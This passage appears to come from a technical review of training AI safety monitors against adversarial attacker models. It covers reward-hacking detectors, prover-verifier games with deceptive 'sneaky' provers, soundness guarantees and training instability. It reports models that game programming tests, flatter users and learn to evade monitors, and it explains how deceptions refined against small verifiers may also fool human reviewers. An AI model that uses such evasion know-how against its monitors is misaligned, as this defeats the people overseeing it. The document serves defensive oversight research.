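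An honest and excellent answer would also earn the Hacker a high R(x) and a high g(x), because its reward doesn't include a test for exploitation. Beigi and colleagues instead check for exploitation when they label the training examples. For each prompt, they have an answer that people preferred and one that people rejected. They label a Hacker answer as an exploit if the reward model scores it above the preferred answer and the internal activity shifts in a different direction from the one that leads from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The form of the Hacker's reward also mattered in their tests. When they used R(x) multiplied by a power of g(x), which pulls the Hacker towards ordinary good answers, the yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, and the chat model trained with the resulting Auditor cheated more.

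In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues froze the Auditor and trained a new copy of the chat model on the reward R(x)g(x)^γ, where g(x) is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine and γ is 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an answer with an estimate of 90% keeps 81% of its reward, and one with an estimate of 20% keeps 4%. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including a comparison in which they retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers and did not use the Auditor.

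| | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | Original reward model with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Length of answer (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Helpfulness barely fell, scoring 78.6 with the Auditor and 79.2 without it, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. Much of the improvement came from finding the exploits, since retraining the reward model on them already helped a good deal, but using the same attacks for a separate detector worked better. Even so, the model ended up gaming tests at almost five times its starting rate.

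The Auditor's AUC averaged 0.82 across the three exploits. Beigi and colleagues also report that it misjudged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine answers and 5.2% to 8.6% of exploits. Those error rates would require an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same data, so they must come from a different and easier test. They are low enough for scaling a reward, but not for a monitor whose flags go to human reviewers.

The exploits also spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only to game programming tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one only on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming programming tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Detection transferred poorly to and from programming. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or on padding recognised the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but the AUC dropped to between 0.55 and 0.62 whenever one of the two tasks was programming. Exploits can therefore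 spread to a kind of task where the detector is close to guessing. Using the sycophancy Auditor to guide training on programming reduced gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on programming reduced it to 19.6%. Training an Auditor on all three exploits together gave results nearly as good as using three specialised Auditors.

This setup differs from the full loop in several ways that limit what carries over to agent monitors. The Auditor judges single answers, requires access to the reward model's internals, and has no limit on false alarms. It also stops learning when the final chat model starts to train against it. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a deliberate evader can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training. Wong and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their frozen probes lost accuracy as the model they monitored was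 trained. But those probes read the internal activity of the model being trained, whereas the Auditor reads a separate, frozen network, so the chat model can influence its score only through the text of its answers.

### Design choices and what they cost

A developer can alternate between training the attacker and training the monitor, keeping the other fixed each time. Each phase then has a clear target, and the miss rate at the end of an attacker phase is easy to interpret. Alternating takes a lot of computing time, however. Five rounds, each as long as a programming run by Wong and colleagues, would take half a million attempts. Most of the benefit may come early. On the training tasks, Man and colleagues' attackers averaged a success rate of 51.0% against the first guardrail, 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two.

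Updating both sides in small steps takes less compute but needs careful pacing. Beigi and colleagues gave the Hacker five updates for every one of the Auditor's. The final rate of test gaming was 18.4% with five updates, 24.1% with three and 22.2% with ten. After a warm-up period, they updated the Auditor only while the Hacker was fooling it, so that the Hacker could catch up when it fell behind. Poor pacing is one cause of the failed runs discussed under instability. BugLab's published algorithm alternates between training the selector and the detector, but its actual program trained both in parallel on constantly refreshed data.

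When a round ends, the developer can continue training the last monitor or go back to the base model and train on everything collected so far. Continuing takes less compute because only the new attacks need processing, but the monitor may get worse at detecting old ones unless the developer keeps a replay pool. Deng and colleagues restart their classifier each round for stability, and *CHILLGuard* (2026), on a Chinese-language safety classifier, describes training the final version from the base model on the accumulated data. Restarting is practical for classifiers as small as these. The one in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) has only 300 million parameters and trains against a generator with 7 billion. For a monitor built on a large language model, restarting every round could take more compute than training the attacker.

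Labels can record whether a trajectory was actually harmful or only which model produced it. Labelling by source takes no extra work and misses no attacks. But when Beigi and colleagues labelled every Hacker answer as an exploit, the Auditor's AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 after filtering and 0.80 with labels from task-specific measurements. A monitor trained on source labels may learn to recognise the attacker's writing style, which a misbehaving agent in deployment won't share. Source labels do suit some purposes. The discriminator in *Fence* (2026) judges only whether a sample is real or synthetic, because it is used to make generated training data more realistic.

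Deng and colleagues save effort by giving each rewritten text the label of the original. Wrong labels then become more common when only the texts that the classifier appears to get wrong are kept for training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of the rewrites of harmful texts are no longer harmful, and that the classifier is right about 90% of both the harmful and the harmless rewrites. It will appear to get 14% of the rewrites wrong: 9.5% that it really missed and 4.5% that it correctly judged harmless. About a third of the new training examples would therefore have a wrong label. If the classifier were right 99% of the time, that share would be 84%, so the problem grows as the classifier improves. Deng and colleagues also filter the texts and have the generator judge its own output, which should reduce the problem.

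Failed attacks are hard to label under any scheme. An agent that tries to delete the backups but mistypes the command has done no harm, yet most developers would want to know about it. If training labels such trajectories harmless, the monitor learns to ignore attempts, and if it labels them harmful, the monitor will also flag muddled work that was never going to hurt anyone. Leaving them out, as in the invented round, avoids both errors but leaves the monitor untrained on a common kind of case.

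The developer also decides how much of the monitor's output the attacker sees. Showing it the numerical score as well as the flag helps when the monitor flags every attempt in a group, because the score still ranks the failed attempts. Beigi and colleagues gave their Hacker the Auditor's probability for every answer. Lowering the weight on that signal from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the final rate of test gaming from 18.4% to 29.6%. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduced gaming slightly, to 17.5%, but also reduced helpfulness by almost five points. The drawback of showing the score is that the attacker may focus on quirks in it that a deployed agent could not find, because that agent would never see the score.

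Man and colleagues tested the opposite error, showing the attacker too little. Their guardrail explains each rejection so that an honest agent can correct its action, but in deployment an attacker can read the explanation too. When the training attacker could read these explanations, a new attacker reached 31.1% of its harmful goals within five attempts against the finished guardrail. When the training attacker saw a fixed phrase instead, the figure was 39.5%, no better than the 39.3% for an untrained guardrail that explains its rejections. Training only against an attacker that never improved gave 35.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the differences may be chance. An untrained guardrail that gave no explanations was as safe as the best of these, at 30.3%, but under attack its agents finished only 58.6% of their honest tasks, compared with 68.4% for the fully trained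 guardrail. In this experiment, co-training allowed the guardrail to give useful explanations with almost no loss of security, but did not make it harder to beat than one that gives no explanations.

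## Soundness, and verifiers trained against deceptive provers

Each miss rate reported so far was measured against a particular attacker. A developer would prefer a guarantee that no attacker can evade the monitor. Computer scientists have studied guarantees of this kind since the 1980s through interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a claim is true. A monitor corresponds to the verifier, and an attack policy to a dishonest prover.

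A verifier is sound if no prover can make it accept a false claim, and complete if an honest prover can get it to accept every true one. Few verifiers are perfect, so Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, use a definition that allows for error:

- Completeness: for every true claim, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: for every false claim and every prover, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s.

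They call a proof system valid if ε_c + ε_s is less than 1. A verifier that accepts everything has errors of 0 and 1, and one that tosses a coin has errors of ½ and ½, so neither is valid.

High average accuracy doesn't imply soundness. Suppose a developer tests a verifier of algebra proofs on 10,000 examples, half of them correct. It accepts all the correct proofs and ten of the wrong ones, so it is right 99.9% of the time. But all ten of the wrong proofs it accepted hide a division by zero, and the verifier accepts every proof that does this. Dividing by zero lets one derive any equation, so a prover that finds the trick can get any false equation accepted every time, and the soundness error is 1.

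Suppose another verifier accepts each wrong proof 30% of the time, at random and independently on each reading. It scores only 85% on the same test. But if the developer has it read each proof ten times and accepts only proofs that pass every time, the soundness error falls to 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Rereading does not help the verifier with the fixed flaw. Language models' errors are often closer to the fixed kind, since even different judges shared blind spots in Wong and colleagues' experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same distinction between guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover and those that limit only an average error over tasks.

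For a monitor, accepting a trajectory means not flagging it. A monitor is perfectly sound if no policy in the attack class can achieve a miss rate above zero, so a claim of soundness has to specify the class. Completeness is a weaker requirement than a low false-positive rate, because a verifier can reject correct proofs in an unfamiliar style and still be complete, as long as the honest prover can learn a style it accepts. But a monitor usually has to accept ordinary work as the agent already does it.

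### Why the order of moves matters

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues asked whether neural networks could learn a proof system by playing against each other. In their game, the prover sends one message about a yes-or-no question, and the verifier answers after reading both. The verifier trains on the logarithmic loss. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to "yes", whatever the correct answer is. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the correct answer is no.

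The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the prover commits first and half the correct answers are yes. The verifier's best response to each message is to report the probability that the answer is yes given that message. These reports average 0.5 however informative the messages are. With uninformative messages, every report is 0.5 and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the messages leave the verifier 90% sure of "yes" half the time and 10% sure the other half, the prover's average loss is 1.20. The prover therefore does best by sending noise, and no proof system develops.

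If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, a good proof system is an equilibrium. But so is a situation in which the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it, because neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the verifier instead sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can adopt the rule "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is correct, and learn nothing about checking proofs.

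The game works when the verifier commits to a rule first and the question comes afterwards. If the rule is sound, the prover can get a "yes" only by sending a valid proof. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound proof systems, provided the verifier can represent such a system. The developer's objective in co-training describes this same monitor-first (Stackelberg) equilibrium.

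Which player should commit to a strategy first depends on the game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a protocol in which an estimator challenges a prover, and the prover commits first. The soundness proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which requires the prover's strategy to be fixed already.

Anil and colleagues also tried the game on small networks. In one task, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image but could look at only part of the image, so the prover told it where to look. They then froze the verifier and trained the prover further, and every "yes" the prover obtained was still correct. When they optimised the messages directly, 99% of the "yes" answers were correct. Under the same attacks, every "yes" from a verifier trained with an always-honest prover was wrong. Anil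 and colleagues recommend this test over accuracy during training, because a verifier can score well in training by noticing some quirk in the prover's messages without checking anything.

### The proof, and what it assumes

Two later papers adapt the theorem to language models that write out solutions to mathematical problems. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses one prover that both finds the answer and explains it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) separates the two jobs. A solver, trained beforehand and then fixed, works out an answer, and a translator rewrites the working as a solution that the verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it must argue for a wrong one. The verifier gives each solution z a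 score v(z) between 0 and 1, and its loss is zero only when it gives 1 to every correct solution it sees and 0 to every wrong one. The translator always gets a higher reward for fulfilling its role than for failing to, and among solutions that fulfil the role, those with higher scores get more reward.

Kim and Lee prove that the verifier and the two translators are in a verifier-first equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete for that translator and sound against every wrong solution. Proving that these properties give an equilibrium is easy, because when they hold, the verifier's loss is already zero and neither translator can improve its score by changing strategy.

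The proof of the other direction is by contradiction. A verifier that judged every solution correctly would have zero loss, so the verifier in any equilibrium must have zero loss too. If it were incomplete, some correct solution from the faithful translator would score below 1, and the verifier's loss would be above zero, which is a contradiction.

Suppose the verifier were unsound, so that it gave some wrong solution z a score above 0. If the sneaky translator currently writes a correct solution to that problem, it is failing in its role and would get a higher reward by writing z. If it writes a wrong solution, that solution must score 0 because the verifier's loss is zero, so switching to z would again increase its reward. Either way the sneaky translator could do better, so this was not an equilibrium. The same argument shows that the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer, since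 otherwise it could increase its reward by doing so.

The proof of soundness assumes that the sneaky translator would find any wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Without this assumption, a verifier could have zero loss and still give a high score to a wrong solution that neither translator has written, because the loss counts only the solutions they write. The soundness of a co-trained monitor also depends on how thoroughly its attacker searched.

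The theorem makes four assumptions, and a real run meets at most one of them.

1. The prover finds its best response among all possible outputs. No run does this. Reinforcement learning explores outputs fairly close to what the original model would write, and a KL penalty keeps it close. Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee also ended many rounds as soon as deceptive solutions scored as well as honest ones, although further training might have found better deceptions.
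2. The verifier can represent a perfect classifier. A perfect judge of proposed answers could solve the problems itself by trying answers in turn, and these experiments deliberately use verifiers too weak for that. A verifier that only recognised good proofs would be enough for the theorem, but nobody has shown that a small language model can be one.
3. The labels are correct. For school mathematics this is nearly true, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. It doesn't check the steps, however, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning counts as correct.
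4. Training reaches the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues say that they have no such guarantee for neural networks and look for an approximate, local equilibrium.

Another obstacle to reaching a verifier-first equilibrium is that the retraining phase of an alternating loop treats the attacks collected so far as fixed. If the monitor moved first, its updates would account for the attacker's next response. Hammond and Adam-Day describe an update rule that does this by including a term for how the prover will shift when the verifier changes, but computing that term exactly is impractical for a large prover. They also recommend updating the prover faster than the verifier, as Beigi and colleagues did with their Hacker and Auditor.

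Training a verifier on its average loss can also leave it exploitable if it can make mistakes. It reduces that loss by doing well on common problems and worse on rare ones, and a deceptive prover can then use the rare ones. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that the game's equilibria no longer match valid proof systems in this case. They restore the match by training the verifier on its worst loss over true claims plus its worst loss over false ones. Finding the worst case is a search problem, so one version of their game adds an adversary that picks the problems. In monitoring, this would be an attacker that chooses which task to sabotage as well as how.

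### Small verifiers and human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran the game on models from the GPT-4 family, using grade-school math word problems. They wanted to make a strong model's solutions easier for people to check, and used a small verifier model in place of the human reader. One prover model played two roles, depending on its prompt. As the helpful prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the sneaky prover, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

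In each round, the verifier trained first, on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from the base model and the provers of all earlier rounds. Solutions from earlier provers were included so that the verifier would still recognise old deceptions. The prover then trained by reinforcement learning against the frozen verifier. Both models started each round from their original weights, so the rounds differed only in the verifier's training data. The two models trained on separate halves of the problems.

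Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones. This didn't prove that the verifier had improved, because sharing weights with the helpful prover might have held the sneaky one back. So Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers, in the sneaky role only, against the finished verifier from each round, using three different reward schemes. This is close to the test that co-training needs, since the new provers had supplied none of the verifier's training data. When the verifier was built with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, none of the new provers found an exploit within 8,000 steps against verifiers from later rounds than the first. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained exploitable under two of the three schemes until the last of five rounds.

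A failed search of 8,000 steps shows that an exploit takes effort to find, and Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks far from complete. The new provers also started from the same model as the ones used in training, so they may have tended to try similar attacks. The smaller verifier's improvement partly reflects selection, because the researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions at that size by looking for settings in which robustness rose over the rounds.

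Of the two rewards tested, the one that broke the theorem's conditions worked better, which the theory doesn't predict. The reward that followed the theorem closely always ranked fulfilling the role above convincing the verifier. The other gave a flat penalty to any solution with a below-average score, even if it fulfilled the role. Under the first reward, the time needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had drifted into different writing styles, so the verifier could easily separate them without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could tell their solutions apart throughout training with the first reward, but with the second it did no better than chance by the last round. Developers of monitors could run the same check with little compute. If a tiny classifier can separate the attacks from the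 harmless trajectories, the monitor may be learning style too.

Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments, after excluding four people who did no better than chance. When a model was trained only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them. People became faster and more accurate over the rounds when judging the helpful prover's solutions.

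The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result. They seemed to catch fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds, which would mean that deceptions refined against a small model also work better on humans. If the pattern is real, the attacks that survive several rounds of co-training with a monitor would also be the hardest for a human reviewer to recognise.

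### The accuracy cost of checkable answers

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", and Kim and Lee put it at about 20 percentage points, with the helpful prover at 60% accuracy and the correctness-only model at 80%. A prover that has to find an answer and present it clearly in the same text may have to give up useful but messy working. Separating the solver from the translator is meant to avoid that.

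Kim and Lee tested this with much smaller models, using Llama-2-7b-chat as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. They ran eight rounds and report the training curves of the first two. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first to write convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows:

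| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the older game | 22.3% |

The decoupled game therefore lost almost no accuracy, but the setup nearly guarantees this, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator complied 99.8% of the time, so the 56.9% is evidence that it copies reliably. There is much less evidence that its solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran no study with human checkers and report no attack by a newly trained prover on the finished verifier. In the one example they print from the eighth round, about library loans, the faithful translator works out 42 books for one day and 126 for the next, then gives the total as 168. The solution is shorter than before,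 but it leaves out the addition, which a checker would want to see.

The 22.3% is also an uncertain measure of the older method. Kim and Lee changed its reward and several other details, gave its sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped in the fourth round when that prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They also note that the prover could not reason before writing its solution, which alone could explain much of the gap. Kirchner and colleagues had already suggested letting one model reason freely and another write up the result, so both teams think better design might reduce the tax.

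### More messages and more provers

All of these provers make their case in one message. In complexity theory, a verifier that can ask questions is thought to be much more powerful. In a textbook example, a prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, and the verifier can test this without comparing them itself. It secretly picks one, shuffles the names of its points, shows the prover the result and asks which network it was. If the two differ, a strong enough prover can always tell. If they are the same network drawn in two ways, the prover can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

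Hammond and Adam-Day built games of this kind for neural networks. Some include a second prover that cannot communicate with the first during questioning, so that the verifier can cross-examine them. In theory, if the provers have unlimited computing power and the verifier is exact, allowing several messages greatly enlarges the set of problems that the verifier can check, and adding a second prover greatly enlarges it again. In an experiment on programming problems, GPT-4o acted as prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a program met its specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically an edit of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the protocols with several messages, with one prover or two, improved accuracy by only around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

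Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems that the verifier got wrong every time. This comes closer to measuring soundness, because a prover could exploit those problems repeatedly. The version with two provers did best on this measure. However, the test used only a fixed set of problems and the provers from training, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method as a guarantee of safety.

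A monitor that reads a finished trajectory is like a verifier that receives only one message from the prover. It would gain some of the power of these protocols if it could question the agent, or compare the answers of two copies that cannot communicate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) adds another option. Because the developer controls the prover's execution, the verifier can return the prover to an earlier point in the conversation and ask something else. The rewound model has no memory of what it said on the other branch, so it cannot adjust its new answers to fit the earlier ones, as a person under questioning could.

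### From mathematical answers to an agent's conduct

The labels are the hardest part to carry over to training monitors. A program can check the answer to a school problem in a fraction of a second, and Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where correct labels are hard or expensive to get. Man and colleagues' program labels agent actions by checking a simulated environment for harm, but it can't label harm that nobody thought to specify.

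Intent creates a deeper problem, because the same actions can be innocent or malicious. Suppose an agent deletes an old database in 1,000 sessions. In 990 of them the owner asked for this in a meeting the monitor has no record of, and in ten the agent is destroying evidence. If the trajectories look alike, a monitor has to flag the same share of both groups, so catching 80% of the malicious deletions means flagging 80% of the legitimate ones. The theorem's perfect classifier doesn't exist in this case, however large the monitor is. The monitor can be sound only by flagging every such deletion, which would make it useless for routine work.

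A developer can avoid the problem by defining harm through its effects or through what the user authorised. Someone could in principle check labels based on either definition, and a monitor given a record of the authorisation might then be able to separate the two groups. But monitors for scheming are meant to detect agents that try to cause harm and fail, which a definition based on effects misses, and agents that do permitted things for bad reasons, which a definition based on authorisation misses.

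*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that the classical theorems on interactive proofs assume a computation with an exact mathematical description. The claim "this trajectory is harmful" has no such description, so researchers look for proofs that still work when part of the computation is a black box, such as a person's judgment. The classical single-prover proofs do not carry over to that setting.

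Even with an exact definition, the monitor has to understand what it reads. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had language models question each other's answers without further training. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the answers that the verifier accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected. A small monitor could have the same problem when an agent does specialised work, and co-training would not necessarily help if the monitor lacks the knowledge to tell a harmful step from a normal one.

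The co-training loop also has no equivalent of the helpful prover that makes completeness achievable in these games. A developer could add one by rewarding the working agent for completing honest tasks in ways the monitor recognises as harmless, for example by showing where the user authorised a deletion before carrying it out. This might reduce false alarms without raising the threshold. But the reward would have to depend on a reliable check that the work was harmless. Otherwise, the developer would be rewarding the agent for avoiding flags, which is how the models in Wong and colleagues' experiments learned to evade their monitors.

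## Instability within a training run

A co-training run is unstable if it diverges, collapses or stops learning. In a diverging run, the updates move both models steadily further from any useful state. In a collapse, one model's outputs all follow a single pattern or become nonsense. A run has stopped learning when one model keeps losing but its weights barely change.

Instability differs from cycling, in which the attacker learns to beat the monitor and the monitor learns to catch the attacker, but neither is better overall after many rounds. A developer can often see instability in the training curves of a single phase, whereas each phase of a cycling run looks healthy.

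### Two players pulling on one number

Suppose only one feature of a trajectory matters, such as how many files the agent opens. Let x be how much higher this feature is in attacks than in harmless work, and let y be its weight in the monitor's suspicion score. The feature then adds xy to an attack's score. The attacker adjusts x to make xy smaller, and the monitor adjusts y to make it larger. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0, where attacks look like harmless work and the monitor ignores the feature.

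Gradient training moves each number a small step in the direction that helps its owner most. If both sides move at once with step size η, then

new x = x − ηy

new y = y + ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them gives (new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the solution grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps it is 2.70 times as large, so the distance is about 1.64 times as large. Each step runs at right angles to the line that leads to the solution, so it ends slightly further out. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, it takes 1,000 steps to go about as far around the solution, and the distance from it still grows by 5%.

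This game comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to tell them from real ones. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proved that simultaneous steps diverge in this game. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) found the same in a GAN with one parameter on each side.

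If the players instead take turns, so that the monitor responds to the attacker's new position, the monitor's update is y + η(new x), and x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved a general version of this in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, the players circle the solution at a distance that stays between 0.97 and 1.03, so they never reach it.

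Two other changes make the monitor and attacker converge to equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues used "optimistic" updates, which follow twice the current gradient minus the previous one to anticipate the opponent's next move. Mescheder and colleagues penalised the discriminator for steep slopes, which in this game means subtracting a multiple of y² from the monitor's objective.

| Updates, with η = 0.1, starting at x = 1 and y = 0 | Distance after 100 steps |
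|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1.02 |
| Simultaneous, optimistic | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, with a penalty of 0.1y² on the monitor | 0.63 |

A round of co-training gives each side many steps in a row, which can undo the benefit of alternating. According to Mescheder and colleagues, the alternating game stays bounded only while η√(nm) is below 2, where n and m are the numbers of steps each side takes per turn. With η = 0.1, turns of more than 20 steps each make the game diverge, because each side overshoots while the other is held fixed. Scores and probabilities have limits in a real system, so overshooting would more likely show up as a jump between strategies.

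Real GANs also showed the problem. When Mescheder and colleagues trained GANs on large image collections without the penalty, the generators soon made only a few kinds of image. Adding the penalty made training stable. Their proof of convergence holds only near the solution, and it assumes that the generator can match the real data exactly. An attacker can't always match harmless work, because it has to do harm. The monitor may therefore still have something to detect, which could make its training steadier than the xy game suggests.

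More recent theory also favours alternating updates. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan and Iyengar, 2025) analyses games like this one with limits on what each player may choose. If the solution lies inside those limits, the error of the average strategy shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps under alternating updates. Under simultaneous updates, it appears to shrink only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. These results apply to the average strategy, but a developer deploys the last monitor, and averaging the weights of neural networks has no such guarantee.

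### When one side stops learning

Two recent systems train language models as attackers and defenders. In both, the defender is the model that answers the user or carries out the task. Neither has a separate monitor that reads a record, so their success rates don't carry over to monitors. However, both use the reinforcement learning that would be used to train an attack policy.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one copy of Llama 3.1 8B plays both attacker and defender. It first rewrites a prompt to make it more deceptive, then answers it. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate copies of Qwen3-8B. The attacker builds a whole task, including the tools and their outputs, and the defender tries to do the legitimate part without causing harm.

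AgentSafeEvo's training program scores each attempt as (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation), so a group with equal rewards provides no training signal, as in Martin and Roger's training. Suppose an attacker makes eight attempts per group and gets a reward of 1 for unflagged harm and 0 otherwise. If 1% of its attempts succeed, 92% of its groups contain no success and provide no signal. That share falls to 43% at a 10% success rate and to under 1% at 50%. An attacker that nearly always succeeds has the same problem, because most of its groups contain no failures.

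A similar problem occurs in GANs, where a discriminator that classifies every sample correctly leaves the generator with a gradient close to zero (Daskalakis et al.). Rewarding the attacker with the monitor's numerical score restores a signal, but not always a useful one. If eight failed attempts have suspicion scores between 0.997 and 0.999, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation turns these tiny differences into full-sized updates, and the attacker may be learning from noise.

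By contrast, a monitor that trains on labelled examples gets a strong correction from a confident miss, because the miss produces a large loss. It gets stuck when its labels carry no usable information. If harmful and harmless trajectories look the same in the record it reads and are equally common, the upward push from the "1" labels and the downward push from the "0" labels cancel out, and it settles on a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 for every trajectory. A monitor that trains by reinforcement learning can also get stuck when every attempt in a group is wrong.

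A successful attacker can stop its opponent from learning. AgentSafeEvo's attacker gets the highest reward for a task that the defender fails on all eight attempts, but the defender learns nothing from such a task. Wang and colleagues therefore weight both models' updates on each task by between 0.5 and 1.5, with higher weights for tasks on which the defender's rewards vary more. The weight changes the size of an update but not its direction, so the attacker still moves towards tasks that the defender always fails, but more slowly.

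### Collapse and stale data

Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for winning but gives no extra reward for finding different ways to win. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, its attacks became less varied during training and settled into a few types, even when the starting prompts had little in common. The attacker was also supposed to preserve the intent of each prompt it rewrote, but its success at this fell to about half because abandoning the intent made winning easier. When the defender trained too, the attacks grew more varied over the run and ended up 21.8% more diverse by a measure of similarity in meaning.

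Training the monitor alongside the attacker protects against collapse, because an attack pattern stops working once the monitor has learned it. However, the monitor is frozen during the attacker's phase of each co-training round, and Liu and colleagues' attacker collapsed under that same condition. A long phase may therefore produce a high miss rate and thousands of attacks that train the monitor on only one pattern. The monitor's side can collapse as well, as in the degenerate runs that Wong and colleagues saw under heavy monitor penalties, where worthless answers were the safest way to avoid a flag.

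Self-RedTeam's defender also nearly collapsed when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that each role normally writes before it acts. Without this reasoning, the model gave harmful answers to only 6% of one set of adversarial prompts, compared with 54% with it. But it also complied with only 47% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks, compared with 92% with reasoning. Similarly, a monitor that raised its scores on every input would detect more attacks but produce too many false positives to be useful.

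Stale data is harder to notice. The monitor trains on attacks that beat its previous version, and the attacker's behavior was shaped by flags that the new monitor would no longer raise. If both models change quickly, each keeps adapting to an outdated version of the other. AgentSafeEvo limits this by generating new tasks and new attempts at every step and updating both models from the same batch. The data is then never more than one step old, but the updates are simultaneous, and simultaneous updates diverge in the xy game.

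Liu and colleagues also train both roles at once, and neither team reports divergence. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because AgentSafeEvo trained for only 120 steps with very small learning rates. Its step sizes aren't comparable with η, but in the xy game with η = 0.01, 120 simultaneous steps would increase the distance by only 0.6%, too little to notice in a noisy training curve.

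### What each remedy costs

Alternating phases keep the attacker's training data from going stale, because the monitor stays fixed while the attacker trains. But they take extra computing time, which can rise as the run goes on. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes 15 rounds of adversarial training, each with a fresh attacker, for malware detectors, which classify computer programs and are much simpler than agent monitors. As the detector improved, the same amount of attacker training found fewer evasions, so later attackers needed more updates. The method also collects successful evasions throughout each attacker's training instead of only at the end. This gives the detector many variants of each sample to learn from and would partly offset a collapse late in the phase.

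Letting one side learn faster helps if that side stays close to its best response, because the slower side's task is then close to an ordinary minimisation problem. Daskalakis and colleagues tried this by training the discriminator several times for each generator update. It worked better than the other standard fixes they tested, but it only narrowed the circling and didn't end it. It didn't help at all in the one-parameter game that Mescheder and colleagues studied, because the discriminator there has no best response. Unless the generator is exactly right, a steeper slope is always better for the discriminator.

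The side that should learn faster is the one that the training objective assumes will respond perfectly. GAN training aims to find the generator that does best against the strongest discriminator, so GAN researchers speed up the discriminator. A monitor's developer wants the monitor that does best against the strongest attacker, which favours a fast attacker. Beigi and colleagues gave their attacker more updates, and Hammond and Adam-Day advise the same for provers. AgentSafeEvo does the reverse and gives its defender three times the attacker's learning rate, but its ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) don't cover that choice. Speeding up either side too much brings back the vanishing signal for the other.

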